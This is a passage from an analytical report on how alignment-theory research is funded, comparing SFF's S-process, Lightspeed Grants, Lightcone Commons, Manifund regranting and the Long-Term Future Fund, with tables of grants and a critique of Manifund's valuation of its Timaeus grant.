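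It also gave away much more than it had planned, $9.62 million in all. The money came in two tranches. SFF's published table shows each total with the first tranche in brackets beside it, so the second tranche is the difference between them. Four lines in the table look like alignment theory:

| Grant | Listed total | First tranche | Second tranche | Amount due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $493,000 | $438,000 | $55,000 | $713,000 |
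| Hebbar Cognition Theory | $269,200 | $203,200 | $66,000 | $269,200 |
| Payor Alignment Research | $266,000 | $210,000 | $56,000 | $266,000 |
| Jha Agent Foundations Research | $100,400 | $85,400 | $15,000 | $100,400 |

Orthogonal, an alignment theory group, had already been awarded a Speculation Grant of $275,000. According to the table's footnotes, this replaced Lightspeed's second tranche but not the first, which was $438,000. Orthogonal was therefore due $713,000, which is $220,000 more than the listed total.

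The three personal grants are described only by short labels, because the table leaves their purposes to a Lightspeed announcement and Lightspeed never published its own list. "Agent Foundations Research" is clear enough. "Alignment Research" could cover almost any work in the field, but Payor's later support from SFF makes theory a reasonable guess. "Cognition Theory" is the least certain of the three.

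The listed totals for the four come to about 12% of Lightspeed's money, a substantial share for a small branch of the field. Other grants with vague labels may also have funded this kind of work. Lightspeed also supported the learning-theoretic agenda through its grant to ALTER.

SFF ran its own round at the same time with different evaluators. Lightspeed fixed its amounts first, and SFF took them into account to avoid overfunding anyone who applied to both. SFF's panel recommended $0 for Orthogonal, but we probably can't infer much from this about the panel's opinion of the group, because Orthogonal already had well over half a million dollars on the way.

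Theorists still had two chances at funding, because a project that found no supporter at SFF could find one at Lightspeed. This advantage came more from the separate evaluators than from separate donors, since Tallinn was the largest funder of both programmes.

### Moskovitz joins SFF

In 2026 Moskovitz became a funder of SFF's main round and supplied 46% of its $63.13 million. The round in the second half of 2023 already had two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, although Manifund calls the 2026 round the first with more than one. Moskovitz's arrival was a much bigger change because the institute's contributions were small by comparison.

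SFF had expected the main round to distribute $14–28 million. Its rounds often exceed their estimates because funders can raise their budgets after seeing the applications. SFF reports that it distributed $21 million in the first half of 2023, against an estimate of $10 million.

As in 2025, the Freedom Track directed far more than SFF had expected. SFF had estimated that the track's three evaluators would direct $2–4 million, but they directed $31.22 million. The Main Track directed $13.49 million, the Fairness Track $8.02 million, and the averaged evaluator the other $10.40 million. About half of the round therefore depended on three people's curves. This strongly favoured any theorist whom one of the three admired, but theorists unknown to all three lost much of the benefit of a twelve-person panel.

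Moskovitz's money makes SFF's grants harder to interpret. Before 2026, a theory grant from SFF mostly showed that Tallinn was willing to fund people his evaluators chose. Now it may also show that Moskovitz is willing to support theory if someone other than Coefficient Giving selects it. He could have several reasons for giving this way, such as wanting a second opinion, and the totals don't show which.

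### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes it as a platform that any serious donor can join, with nearly all the features of SFF's process. Donors can follow one or more evaluators, bring their own, or choose projects themselves. They don't have to commit any money until the end of a round.

Donors and evaluators who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets, rather than taking turns. Suppose Donor A has $3 million to give away and wants a project to receive $100,000, while Donor B has $1 million and wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so A pays $75,000 and B pays $25,000. B then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

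In the example with Ana and Ben, this rule produces the same totals as taking turns with Ana first. Ana pays $100,000 to the theory project and $25,000 each to the lab and the policy institute, and Ben pays the rest. In both versions, a project's only supporter can fund it in full, which is the important feature for theorists.

Several of Habryka's other changes should help theorists:

- Individuals can apply without a fiscal sponsor, and the platform arranges one if their work qualifies as charitable.
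- Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant first.
- Evaluators can stick to subjects they understand instead of looking at every application.
- "Direct grantors" can pay for urgent work immediately, and the next round reimburses them from the first money it allocates to the same project.

The third change could matter most because it lets an evaluator who knows agent foundations spend all their time on it. But it also makes theory depend even more on whether the platform has such evaluators and whether donors follow them. The platform seems to have them for now: the fifteen evaluators confirmed by 1 November included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who have all worked on agent foundations at MIRI.

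Habryka initially expected donors to give $15–25 million in the first round, but by November the platform expected about $45 million. Applications closed on 23 August and recommendations were due around 23 October. The donors appear to have made their decisions, because the prediction-market company Manifold Markets announced on 1 November that they had agreed to give it $275,000. At that date Lightcone Commons had published neither a list of grants nor a total, so outsiders could not tell how much had gone to theory. It planned to close a second round in mid-December and eventually to hold one every month.

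Lightcone Infrastructure also hosts a much smaller programme, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms manages. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off, and theorists have long found this property hard to define for an agent that pursues goals. The fund's first round, run by email, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500. By the end of September, the fund had also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work.

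An average award would pay for only about one month of research at CORAL's costs, though a frugal independent researcher could live on it for longer. But the fund gives theorists a manager who specialises in their problem, which the larger rounds don't. Its second round was due to move onto Lightcone Commons, where other donors could add to its awards.

### Overworked evaluators

Some of the sharpest criticism of SFF comes from its own evaluators. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), Zach, a Main Track evaluator, complained that the work took far more than the promised 30 hours, that the software was full of bugs, and that applicants waited five months between the deadline and a decision. Another evaluator in the round endorsed the whole post. Mowshowitz also thought the specific criticisms were valid and said he had sometimes spent several times the 30 hours, but he still viewed SFF positively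 overall.

Evaluators had to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and rating each for interest, which allows about 18 to 24 seconds per application. They also had to form an opinion on at least 50. If they had spent all of their 30 hours on those 50, they would have had 36 minutes for each, which isn't enough to check a serious proof. Evaluators must therefore rely heavily on what they already know about an applicant and on people they trust. This probably favours established theorists over unknown ones with equally good ideas.

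Zach also found that some evaluators' curves didn't match their beliefs. One evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed them after Zach objected. Another participant, who thought Zach might be referring to them, replied that the curves had made more sense in context. An error like this would hardly affect a lone theorist who needs $200,000, but similar errors about smaller sums could.

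SFF's staff replied that proposals had risen from about 120 to about 200 in a year, while most of the required work had stayed the same. They pointed out that evaluators could divide the detailed assessments among themselves, and that Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May for applicants who couldn't wait. They also defended the long application form, saying a shorter one would attract more low-effort proposals. These replies are reasonable, but evaluators still have no more time to read mathematics.

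Despite the problems he described, Zach thought SFF's decisions were moderately good, and guessed that its grants achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Lightcone Commons tries to fix several of those problems, and he has since joined it as an evaluator.

### Conflicts of interest

Alignment theory is a small field, so the people best able to judge an application often know the applicant or compete with them for funding. In 2025, two of SFF's Main Track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI, which received one of the largest recommendations in the round.

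The published figures are fairly reassuring about this case. Only $46,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000, about 3%, came from the Main Track, and nothing shows that Bourgon or Soares recommended any of it. The rest came from the Freedom Track, where neither was an evaluator, though they could still have influenced their colleagues in discussion. The Main Track also recommended $251,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, and MIRI was the fiscal sponsor for half of that programme's grant. Outsiders can't check who recommended what, because SFF publishes amounts by track, not by person, and three of the twelve evaluators were anonymous.

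Evaluators on Lightcone Commons earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them, and the platform charges another 3%, with discounts for large donors. At full rates, $45 million would generate $900,000 for evaluators and $1.35 million for the platform. This gives evaluators a financial incentive to persuade donors to follow their advice, though not to favour any particular project. Habryka runs the platform, selects most of its evaluators and is one himself.

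His answer to such worries is openness among the participants. Donors can read almost all the evaluations before they commit money, watch evaluators debate, and stop following anyone whose judgement they doubt. This protects donors who have the time. Habryka suggests about 10 hours for someone who doesn't already know and trust an evaluator, which may not be enough to discover that an evaluator is friends with an applicant.

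### Who can block a grant

The S-process helps unpopular projects only if nobody else can stop the grant, and SFF's 2026 round made that condition uncertain. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process for SFF, asked a panel of outside organisations to review 30–35 of the proposed grants and either give a positive or negative opinion on each or abstain.

SFC initially told evaluators and Speculators that the panel could approve or veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls this a mistake caused by internal confusion. The panel only gave advice, and SFC decided which grants to handle. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the miscommunication. He acknowledged a backlash from some evaluators and said SFC had declined to handle some grants they had recommended.

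SFC argues that it shares responsibility for the effects of the grants it handles, so it should be free to refuse one when the risks seem to outweigh the benefits. SFC's wish for this power is understandable, because the S-process makes it more likely that someone will support a harmful project. But five of the panel's nine members are anonymous, and SFC keeps each organisation's opinions confidential. Three of the four named members (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) had received SFF recommendations the year before. An applicant could therefore lose a grant partly on a competitor's advice without knowing it.

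The dispute seems to have centred on advocacy, so theory was probably not the main target. SFC says it does not want to fund work likely to inflame public debate about AI, and a paper on decision theory is unlikely to do that. Theorists can still lose funding for reasons unrelated to their research, as Wentworth did when SFF withdrew its recommendation over his public statements.

Participants in Lightcone Commons cannot block each other's grants. Habryka can refuse to process a particular payment, but the donor can then send the money directly.

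### Dependence on a few donors

In the S-process, many people judge the applications, but the money can still come from one person. Tallinn was SFF's only funder in 2025 and supplied 54% of its main round in 2026. He also helps choose the evaluators, decides how much to trust each of them, and can change the final amounts. If he lost interest in alignment theory or lost his fortune, even a panel of enthusiastic theorists could do little to maintain the field's funding.

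A varied panel doesn't guarantee varied grants either. After the second round of 2021, Mowshowitz observed in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* that most of the money had gone to organisations explicitly associated with effective altruism, the movement from which many AI safety funders came.

SFF has tried to bring in other donors. Its matching pledges require grantees to raise money elsewhere, and its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends additional grants for other philanthropists to make. Lightcone Commons lets donors join directly if they might give at least $50,000 in the coming round.

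So far, though, the largest known contributors to the Commons are Tallinn and Moskovitz, who also paid for SFF's 2026 round. Habryka's tentative list of contributions at launch totalled roughly $24 million, including about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million that Tallinn would give if others gave as much. The platform has not published a breakdown of the $45 million it later expected. Mowshowitz hopes that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who become rich when those companies go public will use it too. Until many new donors join, theorists who apply to both SFF and the Commons will be assessed by two panels of evaluators but will depend largely on money from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

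## Regranting through Manifund

The FTX Future Fund pioneered regranting, in which each regrantor can recommend grants from a personal budget without a committee's approval. Manifund adopted the model in 2023 with about $2 million. A regrantor resembles one of SFF's Speculators, except that no panel assesses the project afterwards.

By mid-2026, regrantors had given $5.1 million to 201 projects in 331 grants, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Little of the money that can be classified went to alignment theory. But the grant that Manifund cites most often as a success went to Timaeus, whose work is partly theoretical.

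### From proposal to payment

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund to spend six months finding out whether "developmental interpretability" was a viable research programme. They planned to use singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn, to study abrupt changes during training and the internal structure these changes might produce. They said they had secured no other funding and had also applied to Lightspeed Grants and SFF.

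Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had mentored Hoogland, gave $100,000 from his regranting budget. Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money from theirs, partly because Hubinger had endorsed the project, and Marcus Abramovitch also contributed. The four gave $143,200 in total, and none of them needed the others' approval.

Manifund screens each grant to check that it is legitimate, legal and consistent with its charitable mission. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but expects to defer to regrantors most of the time, so the regrantor is usually the only person who has to judge the research. Regrantors can support projects they are involved in, but Manifund examines those grants more strictly, and regrantors generally can't pay their own salaries.

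Once Manifund approves a grant, the money goes into the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. In 2023 Manifund expected the whole process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation between regrantor and recipient. Manifund (2025) reports that, when necessary, money can reach the recipient's bank less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. A full SFF round takes far longer. Manifund also handles fiscal sponsorship, so an independent theorist doesn't have to find a charity first.

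### Arguments for and against

The best argument for regranting is that regrantors know things donors don't. A donor might know that Hubinger is an expert on alignment, but not which of his former students deserve funding. Adam Gleave, another regrantor, likewise gave someone he had mentored $10,500 for introductory resources on singular learning theory.

Critics ask why donors should trust part-time grantmakers when full-time ones exist. Manifund (2026) answers that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because most experts know of a few good opportunities that nobody else has noticed. That's plausible for small budgets, but Manifund's first year gives some reason to doubt it for large ones. Five well-known regrantors had budgets of up to about $400,000 each, but most were too busy to look for projects, and much of the money was still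 unspent a couple of weeks before the end of the year. The regrantors then recommended so many grants that Manifund had to reject two it would otherwise have approved.

Manifund can reward a regrantor's good judgement with a larger budget. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* reports that the platform raised Hubinger's and Abramovitch's budgets by $50,000 each within weeks of the launch. But theoretical research takes years to assess, so such early rewards depend on how promising a project looks.

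The main disadvantage of relying on regrantors' private knowledge is that it mostly covers people they already know. Anyone can post a proposal, but Manifund noted in its review of 2023 that regrantors generally preferred to fund projects they had initiated themselves, so a theorist outside their networks has a much worse chance of getting funded.

The choice of regrantors can also look like favouritism. When the programme launched, a commenter objected that Manifund had given a $50,000 budget to Weinberg, who was in a relationship with its founder, Austin Chen, and had no record as a grantmaker. Chen replied that they had recently married, that he had consulted Manifund's advisers before hiring her, and that they both had budgets mainly to test the site as users. He invited critics to judge her grants. Her contribution to Timaeus looks good, although Hubinger had already vouched for the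 project.

Another commenter, who had worked on the LTFF, preferred its practice of averaging several people's votes. Chen thought this made sense above some threshold, perhaps $100,000, but favoured speed for small grants. Individual regrantors still went on to make grants above that size. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to the research organisation Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, and Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), a review for Manifund, lists both as poor fits for regranting, though Hendrycks disputed this. Manifund deserves credit for publishing the criticism, although it had already made the grants.

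Richardson thinks a project is a better bet if several regrantors support it. This is true if they judge it independently, but the Timaeus grant shows how one endorsement can attract the next. Another regrantor, Joel Becker, reports in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that he was the first donor to nearly all the projects he funded and that others sometimes deferred to his reasoning. A grant backed by four regrantors may therefore have received little more than one careful assessment.

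The grants are also small, averaging about $13,700 in the 2025 cycle (second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026). That would pay for less than four weeks of one researcher's time at CORAL, Kosoy's group. Manifund sees regrants as seed money that lets a project start before larger funders take over. This works well if a larger funder is interested, but many theorists had few to turn to.

### How much went to theory

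Regrantors gave about $2.0 million in the 2025 cycle. The table lists the grants that could count as alignment theory. The strict count includes only conceptual research projects. The generous count adds projects whose connection to theory is less certain, as well as organisations and events that support theory alongside other work.

| Project | Amount | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
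| Acausal research and interventions | $80,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Synthesizing Standalone World-Models | $40,000 | Yes | Yes |
| PIBBSS | $25,000 | No | Yes |
| Groundless Alignment Residency | $15,000 | No | Yes |
| Systems that "give a damn" | $12,000 | No | Yes |
| Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics | $10,000 | No | Yes |
| Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar | $5,000 | No | Yes |
| Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars | $2,000 | No | Yes |
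| **Total** | **$189,000** | **$120,000 (6%)** | **$189,000 (9%)** |

It is debatable whether the largest item, on acausal interactions, belongs in the strict share. Agents interact acausally when they affect each other's choices by reasoning about one another, without any causal contact. Decision theory covers such interactions, but someone could argue that the subject isn't about making AI systems pursue intended goals. Without this item, the strict share falls to 2%.

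Broadening the definition of theoretical research would change the share even more than narrowing it. Forethought, which studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000, more than any other project. Neither count includes it because its work, though conceptual, is mostly strategy. Adding it would raise the share under the generous count to about 28%.

Even $189,000 is small compared with what SFF spends on theory. SFF's 2025 recommendation for the Eisenstat Research Program alone was about three times as large. Regranting accounts for only about a third of the $6 million a year that now passes through Manifund, so theorists may have received more from other donors on the site, although Kosoy's own bid there raised nothing.

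The figures for 2023 are less complete. Manifund paid out $2.01 million in grants that year, about $1.92 million of it from regrantors. Its review describes two grants related to singular learning theory, the $143,200 for Timaeus and the $10,500 for introductory resources. Together they made up 8% of the regrantors' money. But the Timaeus proposal's immediate priority was to gather experimental evidence, so a strict count of theoretical work would include only the smaller grant, or about 0.5%.

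Both shares are minimums because the review describes only some of the year's 54 grants, but its figures allow a rough upper limit. Technical AI safety projects received $1.57 million, including $400,000 for language model experiments led by Ethan Perez and $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. If all the rest had gone to theory, theory's share would have been about 44%. The true figure was surely much lower, since the rest includes $150,000 for the training programme MATS and $25,000 for Joseph Bloom's interpretability research. Theory may have had a larger share in 2023 than in 2025, but the known grants don't show that it did.

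That leaves about $1.2 million granted between the two cycles. At least $740,000 of it went to four projects that were clearly not theory: Epoch AI's confidential benchmark, the Center for AI Safety's publishing project, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, and SaferAI, which works on AI risk management.

### The choice of regrantors

Each regrantor's total grants in the 2025 cycle show how much the results depended on who had the money. The amounts are approximate because Manifund rounds most of them.

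| Regrantor | Total given | Theory, generous count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | $450,000 | $11,000 | 2% |
| Joel Becker | $351,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Gavin Leech | $168,000 | $35,000 | 21% |
| Richard Ngo | $120,000 | $20,000 | 17% |
| Thomas Larsen | $100,000 | $80,000 | 80% |
| Lauren Mangla | $100,000 | $30,000 | 30% |
| Everyone else | $711,000 | $13,000 | 2% |

Larsen gave only 5% of the money but two-thirds of the strict total for theory. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Becker, who worked at the AI evaluation organisation METR, together gave 40% of the money, almost none of it to theory. If Becker had divided $351,000 in the same proportions as Larsen did, theory's share by the generous count would have risen from 9% to about 23%.

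This assumes that the second Larsen could have found enough good theory projects, and the real one supported only two. To explain the acausal research grant, Larsen praised the team's clarity of thought and mentioned positive references from several trusted people. Habryka had similarly relied on references when he recommended the LTFF's grant to Kosoy. A shortage of proposals could therefore explain part of the result, but regrantors choosing at the same time from the same public site differed too much for it to explain everything.

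Manifund's plans for 2026 probably won't change this much. Manifund (2026) published a list of 34 people it would like as regrantors, in categories such as investors, AI company employees, founders and policy specialists. There is no category for theorists, and Hoogland and Ngo are perhaps the closest to being theorists. Manifund favoured people who have few other ways to make grants, and its list overlaps little with the evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Those evaluators include several agent-foundations researchers, so a theorist may do better applying to Lightcone Commons.

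### Did the Timaeus grant repay the programme?

Hoogland's group launched as Timaeus in October 2023 and received $455,000 from SFF later that autumn. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) lists two grants totalling $1,557,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2025, and Manifund puts Open Philanthropy's total funding for Timaeus that year at about $3.5 million. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which soon received its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

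Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats these grants as if they were investments in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and compares this with the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

$32,000,000 ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53.

By this calculation, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth 53 times as much, or $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund reports as its entire regranting budget to date.

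The 20% isn't obviously too generous. Resolution names seven founders: four from Timaeus and three, including Geoffrey Irving, from the UK AI Security Institute. Three of the seven were already on Timaeus's core team when it applied to Manifund in 2023. But the conclusion also depends on other assumptions, and a modest change to any one of them removes the surplus.

| Assumption | Value of the $143,000 |
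|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | $7.6 million |
| Count only the guaranteed $108 million of Resolution's grant | $5.15 million |
| Credit Timaeus with 10% of the grant instead of 20% | $3.8 million |
| Assume half of the value would have arisen anyway | $3.8 million |
| Allow for dilution, with 20% of the startup sold each year | $3.9 million |

The last row follows from Manifund's analogy. It assumes that the startup sells the same share every year, and each sale shrinks earlier investors' stakes. If the share is 20%, the first investors keep 0.8³, or about 51%, of their original stake after the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The grant repays the programme only if the startup sells less than about 12% a year.

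Manifund's calculation accounts for the other early funder by applying the same rate of return to SFF's $455,000, which would make that grant worth about $24 million. Manifund arguably should get a higher rate because its money came first, but the calculation treats all donations in a year as a single round.

It doesn't account for what would have happened without the regrantors. Hoogland's group had already applied to SFF, and Richardson thinks it would probably have got its later funding anyway. Hoogland says the early money let the group start months sooner, and is "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support played a significant role in winning later grants. Grantees have reasons to be generous to their first funders, but Hoogland also knows the history better than most people. The grant would need to be responsible for at least 68% of the $7.6 million to have repaid the whole programme,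 and a few months' head start and a useful endorsement were probably worth much less than that.

If one grant really did produce more value than the whole programme cost, the programme was worthwhile as long as the other grants did no serious harm, even if Manifund singled out that grant as the best of 201 projects. The selection matters more for a donor deciding whether to fund the next round, because one such success is little evidence of how often another will occur.

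A more basic problem is that the calculation measures fundraising. Coefficient Giving is prepared to spend the $160 million on Resolution's research, which shows that a large funder has high hopes for it. If Resolution spent all the money and discovered nothing, Manifund's figure would stay the same. The research itself would provide better evidence. Richardson cites many papers by Timaeus and its collaborators and believes they have confirmed that abrupt changes in training matter, but he says his understanding of the field is shallow. The grant was probably an excellent use of $143,200, but that is a much smaller claim than Manifund's.

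### Where the money came from

An anonymous donor, "D", gave $1.5 million, which covered most of the regranting in 2023, and personally chose the large regrantors, including Hubinger. Manifund funded the small regrantors itself, mainly from a general-support grant from SFF. The $43,200 that Weinberg, Kidd and Abramovitch gave to Timaeus came from these smaller budgets, so SFF probably funded Timaeus indirectly before making its own grant.

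Manifund also asked Open Philanthropy to fund the programme. Its *OpenPhil Grant Application* proposed recruiting more regrantors, increasing the budgets of the best ones and helping Open Philanthropy decentralise its giving. The application failed, as did a similar one to Lightspeed Grants.

Manifund raised $2.25 million for its 2025 regranting programme from donors it did not name in its announcement. It told regrantors that the donors were not keen to fund projects that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded. This suggests that the money came from other sources, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from Open Philanthropy or its main donors. For 2026 Manifund sought between $2 million and $5 million, and invited people with at least $50,000 to give, especially employees of AI companies, to become regrantors with their own money.

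Open Philanthropy sometimes funded projects after regrantors had found them. For example, it gave $5,000 to Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research after one of its grantmakers read about it in a post by Chen. Since 2026 it has also funded some regranting under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Resolution's grant includes a small regranting budget, and Resolution plans to spend part of it on alignment research by people outside the organisation.

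## The Long-Term Future Fund and the Open Philanthropy money in it

Open Philanthropy declined to fund Manifund's regranting programme, but it gave millions of dollars to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supported both Kosoy and Wentworth. In 2022, Open Philanthropy supplied 40–45% of the LTFF's income. It therefore partly funded some alignment theory, although the LTFF's managers chose the recipients. The amount is hard to determine because some figures are missing and a grant from pooled money can fairly be divided among the donors in more than one way.

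### How the fund chose its grants

In August 2023 the LTFF's part-time managers included Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure; Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the safety group ARC Evals; Lauro Langosco, a doctoral student working on AI safety; and Thomas Larsen, who ran the Center for AI Policy. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023), fund managers Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, posting as Linch and calebp, wrote that the fund relied on people with such jobs partly because grantmakers get little feedback on their decisions. Managers could claim $60 an hour, though many volunteered.

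Each application had a lead manager, other managers could also examine it, and a vote decided whether it met the fund's threshold. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe a general policy of leaning towards a grant when one manager is very excited and the rest are neutral. Their example is a $99,330 grant to a group that maintains AI safety websites. The lead manager strongly supported it and two others weren't convinced, but it passed the vote.

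This resembles the S-process, except that the LTFF pooled its managers' scores. Suppose three managers score a theory project out of 10, on an invented scale where funding requires an average of at least 6. Scores of 10, 5 and 5 average 6.7, which is enough, but scores of 10, 3 and 3 average only 5.3. One enthusiastic manager could therefore get a theorist funded if the others were indifferent, but not if they were sceptical. In the S-process, the same supporter could have funded the project however low the others rated it.

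The fund also raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022, when there was less money for this kind of work in general. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 28% of the grants from earlier in 2022 would have failed the new standard. In mid-2023 the fund itself was short of money and put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that passed. If both cuts had applied to the early 2022 grants, only about 43% (0.72 × 0.6) would have gone ahead without delay.

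| Period | Share of applications accepted, excluding immediate rejections |
|---|---|
| August to December 2021 | 54% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 50% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 24% |

Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, so the falling acceptance rate reflects more competition as well as less money. A theorist whose work hadn't changed could have been funded in spring 2022 and rejected in autumn 2023.

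### Why it funded particular theorists

Most LTFF grants got only a one-line public description, but the managers explained a few of them at length.

The fund gave Alexander Turner $30,000 in 2020 for his work on theorems about when AI systems tend to seek power, $30,000 in 2021 to formalise the problem of avoiding side effects, and $31,500 in 2022 to supplement a fellowship. In 2023 Habryka recommended another $220,000 for a year's work on interpretability and shard theory, an account of how training shapes an agent's values. The fund had approved this grant but not yet paid it when it published its explanation of the grant.

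Habryka wrote that he disagreed quite strongly with the directions Turner had chosen, and that the work on power-seeking had never excited him much. But he thought the grants to Turner were "probably among the best grants the LTFF has made in recent years". Habryka had thought Turner's approach would be fruitless, and Turner had found more of interest in it than Habryka expected. Habryka considered it more important to reward research that showed he was partly wrong than research whose effects he could predict. He regretted the formal style of the power-seeking papers, which had led people to read too much into the theorems.

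Joe Collman's work was more conceptual. In 2021 he received $35,000, his third LTFF grant, to study amplification, in which people use AI assistance to supervise AI systems on tasks they couldn't judge alone. Adam Gleave explained the grant in the report *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021). Collman had discovered a new problem with debate, a related proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He also suggested splitting each debater into separate agents, one of them behind a "veil of ignorance". Gleave found this promising but couldn't fully assess it because Collman hadn't yet written it up in detail.

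Gleave was uneasy about how little Collman had published after several years of funding. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because high-risk research may produce nothing for a while, but planned to give more weight to concrete output if Collman applied again.

The 2023 report also confirms that the fund made Kosoy a second grant of $100,000, which covered half her stipend for two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paid the other half. This brings the traceable grants for her agenda to about $1.1 million, excluding MIRI's share. Habryka again relied mostly on references, and said he had found nobody who could explain the work to him in a fairly straightforward way.

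In all three cases, the manager backed a researcher whose theory he doubted or could only partly evaluate. An LTFF grant is therefore decent evidence that someone well informed thought highly of the researcher, but much weaker evidence that the fund believed in the research programme.

### Where the fund's money came from

Jaan Tallinn, an important early donor, gave the LTFF $675,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in the first half of 2021 and $1,417,000 in the second half. The second gift was the largest grant listed in SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). The two gifts total $2.09 million, equal to 44% of the $4.7 million the LTFF granted between late 2020 and the end of 2021, though the second probably also paid for some grants in 2022. Habryka was an SFF evaluator in both rounds while also an LTFF manager, but nothing published shows whether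 he recommended these gifts.

Tallinn gave another $564,000 through SFF in the second half of 2023 and $197,659 through Lightspeed Grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). His known contributions therefore total at least $2.85 million.

Open Philanthropy gave more, but its published grants combine the LTFF with a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which mainly supports the effective altruism community. It made three awards in 2022 and 2023:

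- $7,783,000 over two years, which Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2022) dates to February 2022.
- $3,150,000 in May 2023, of which $150,000 was for operating expenses.
- $5,026,513 in December 2023, partly for operating expenses.

Open Philanthropy does not say how any of these awards was split between the two funds. For 2022, EA Funds gave two figures for Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's funding. Bergal and colleagues put it at about 45%, while Zhang and Parikh put it at 40%. The LTFF took in $7.4 million that year, so Open Philanthropy's share was $3.0–3.3 million.

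These percentages are probably rough. Zhang and Parikh also report that Open Philanthropy supplied 84% of the sister fund's $10 million. The two shares total about $11.4 million for 2022 alone, but Open Philanthropy's February award was $7.8 million for two years. Either the percentages are too high or Open Philanthropy gave the funds other money that year.

| Period | Granted by the LTFF | From Open Philanthropy | From Tallinn |
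|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 to end of 2021 | $4.7M | unknown | $2.09M |
| 2022 | about $12M | about $3.0–3.3M | unknown |
| 2023 | $5.4M (May 2023 to March 2024) | about $3.5M, plus up to $3M | $0.76M |

The $3.5 million comes from a matching arrangement, and the "up to $3M" is the LTFF's part of the May 2023 award, the exact size of which is unknown. On these figures, Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF between $6.5 million and $9.8 million over the two years, or 19–28% of the nearly $35 million the fund granted in its lifetime. Any Open Philanthropy money from before 2022 or after 2023 would raise the share.

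### The separation of 2023

Open Philanthropy and the LTFF were linked by staff as well as money. Asya Bergal became the LTFF's chair in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later. Her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised Parikh, who ran EA Funds. Open Philanthropy also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs in the year to August 2023.

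That August, EA Funds announced that it wanted to be visibly independent of Open Philanthropy. It hoped this would bring more perspectives into grantmaking, make small projects less reliant on one funder, and leave people freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. It also wanted to be able to support work that Open Philanthropy considered less promising. Open Philanthropy proposed some of the changes, partly to limit the risk that either organisation's actions would damage the other's reputation. Bergal agreed to step down as chair, and Parikh began reporting to a different board member.

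These changes affected the fund's governance more than the kind of research it favoured. Zhang and Parikh didn't expect its worldview to shift much, though they thought the fund would become a little less likely to repeat Open Philanthropy's mistakes.

In the largest change, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match, giving $2 for every $1 that others donated, up to $3.5 million for each fund over six months. Public donations now increased the amount Open Philanthropy gave. Previously, an extra dollar from the public might have led Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less, so the donor would in effect have paid for some other Open Philanthropy project.

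Open Philanthropy did not match gifts from donors who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year or who seemed to give the wider field more than $20 million. Zabel explained that matching them would make the funds more dependent on existing major donors. Tallinn's gifts may therefore not have qualified.

The LTFF needed to raise $1.75 million from other donors to collect the full $3.5 million match. It had raised about $1.1 million by mid-September and reached the target in December. Its sister fund had collected only $1.3 million of its own match by then, so the LTFF seems to have been more popular with outside donors. Open Philanthropy's award of just over $5 million that December probably covered both matches, which came to $4.8 million.

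### Dividing the credit

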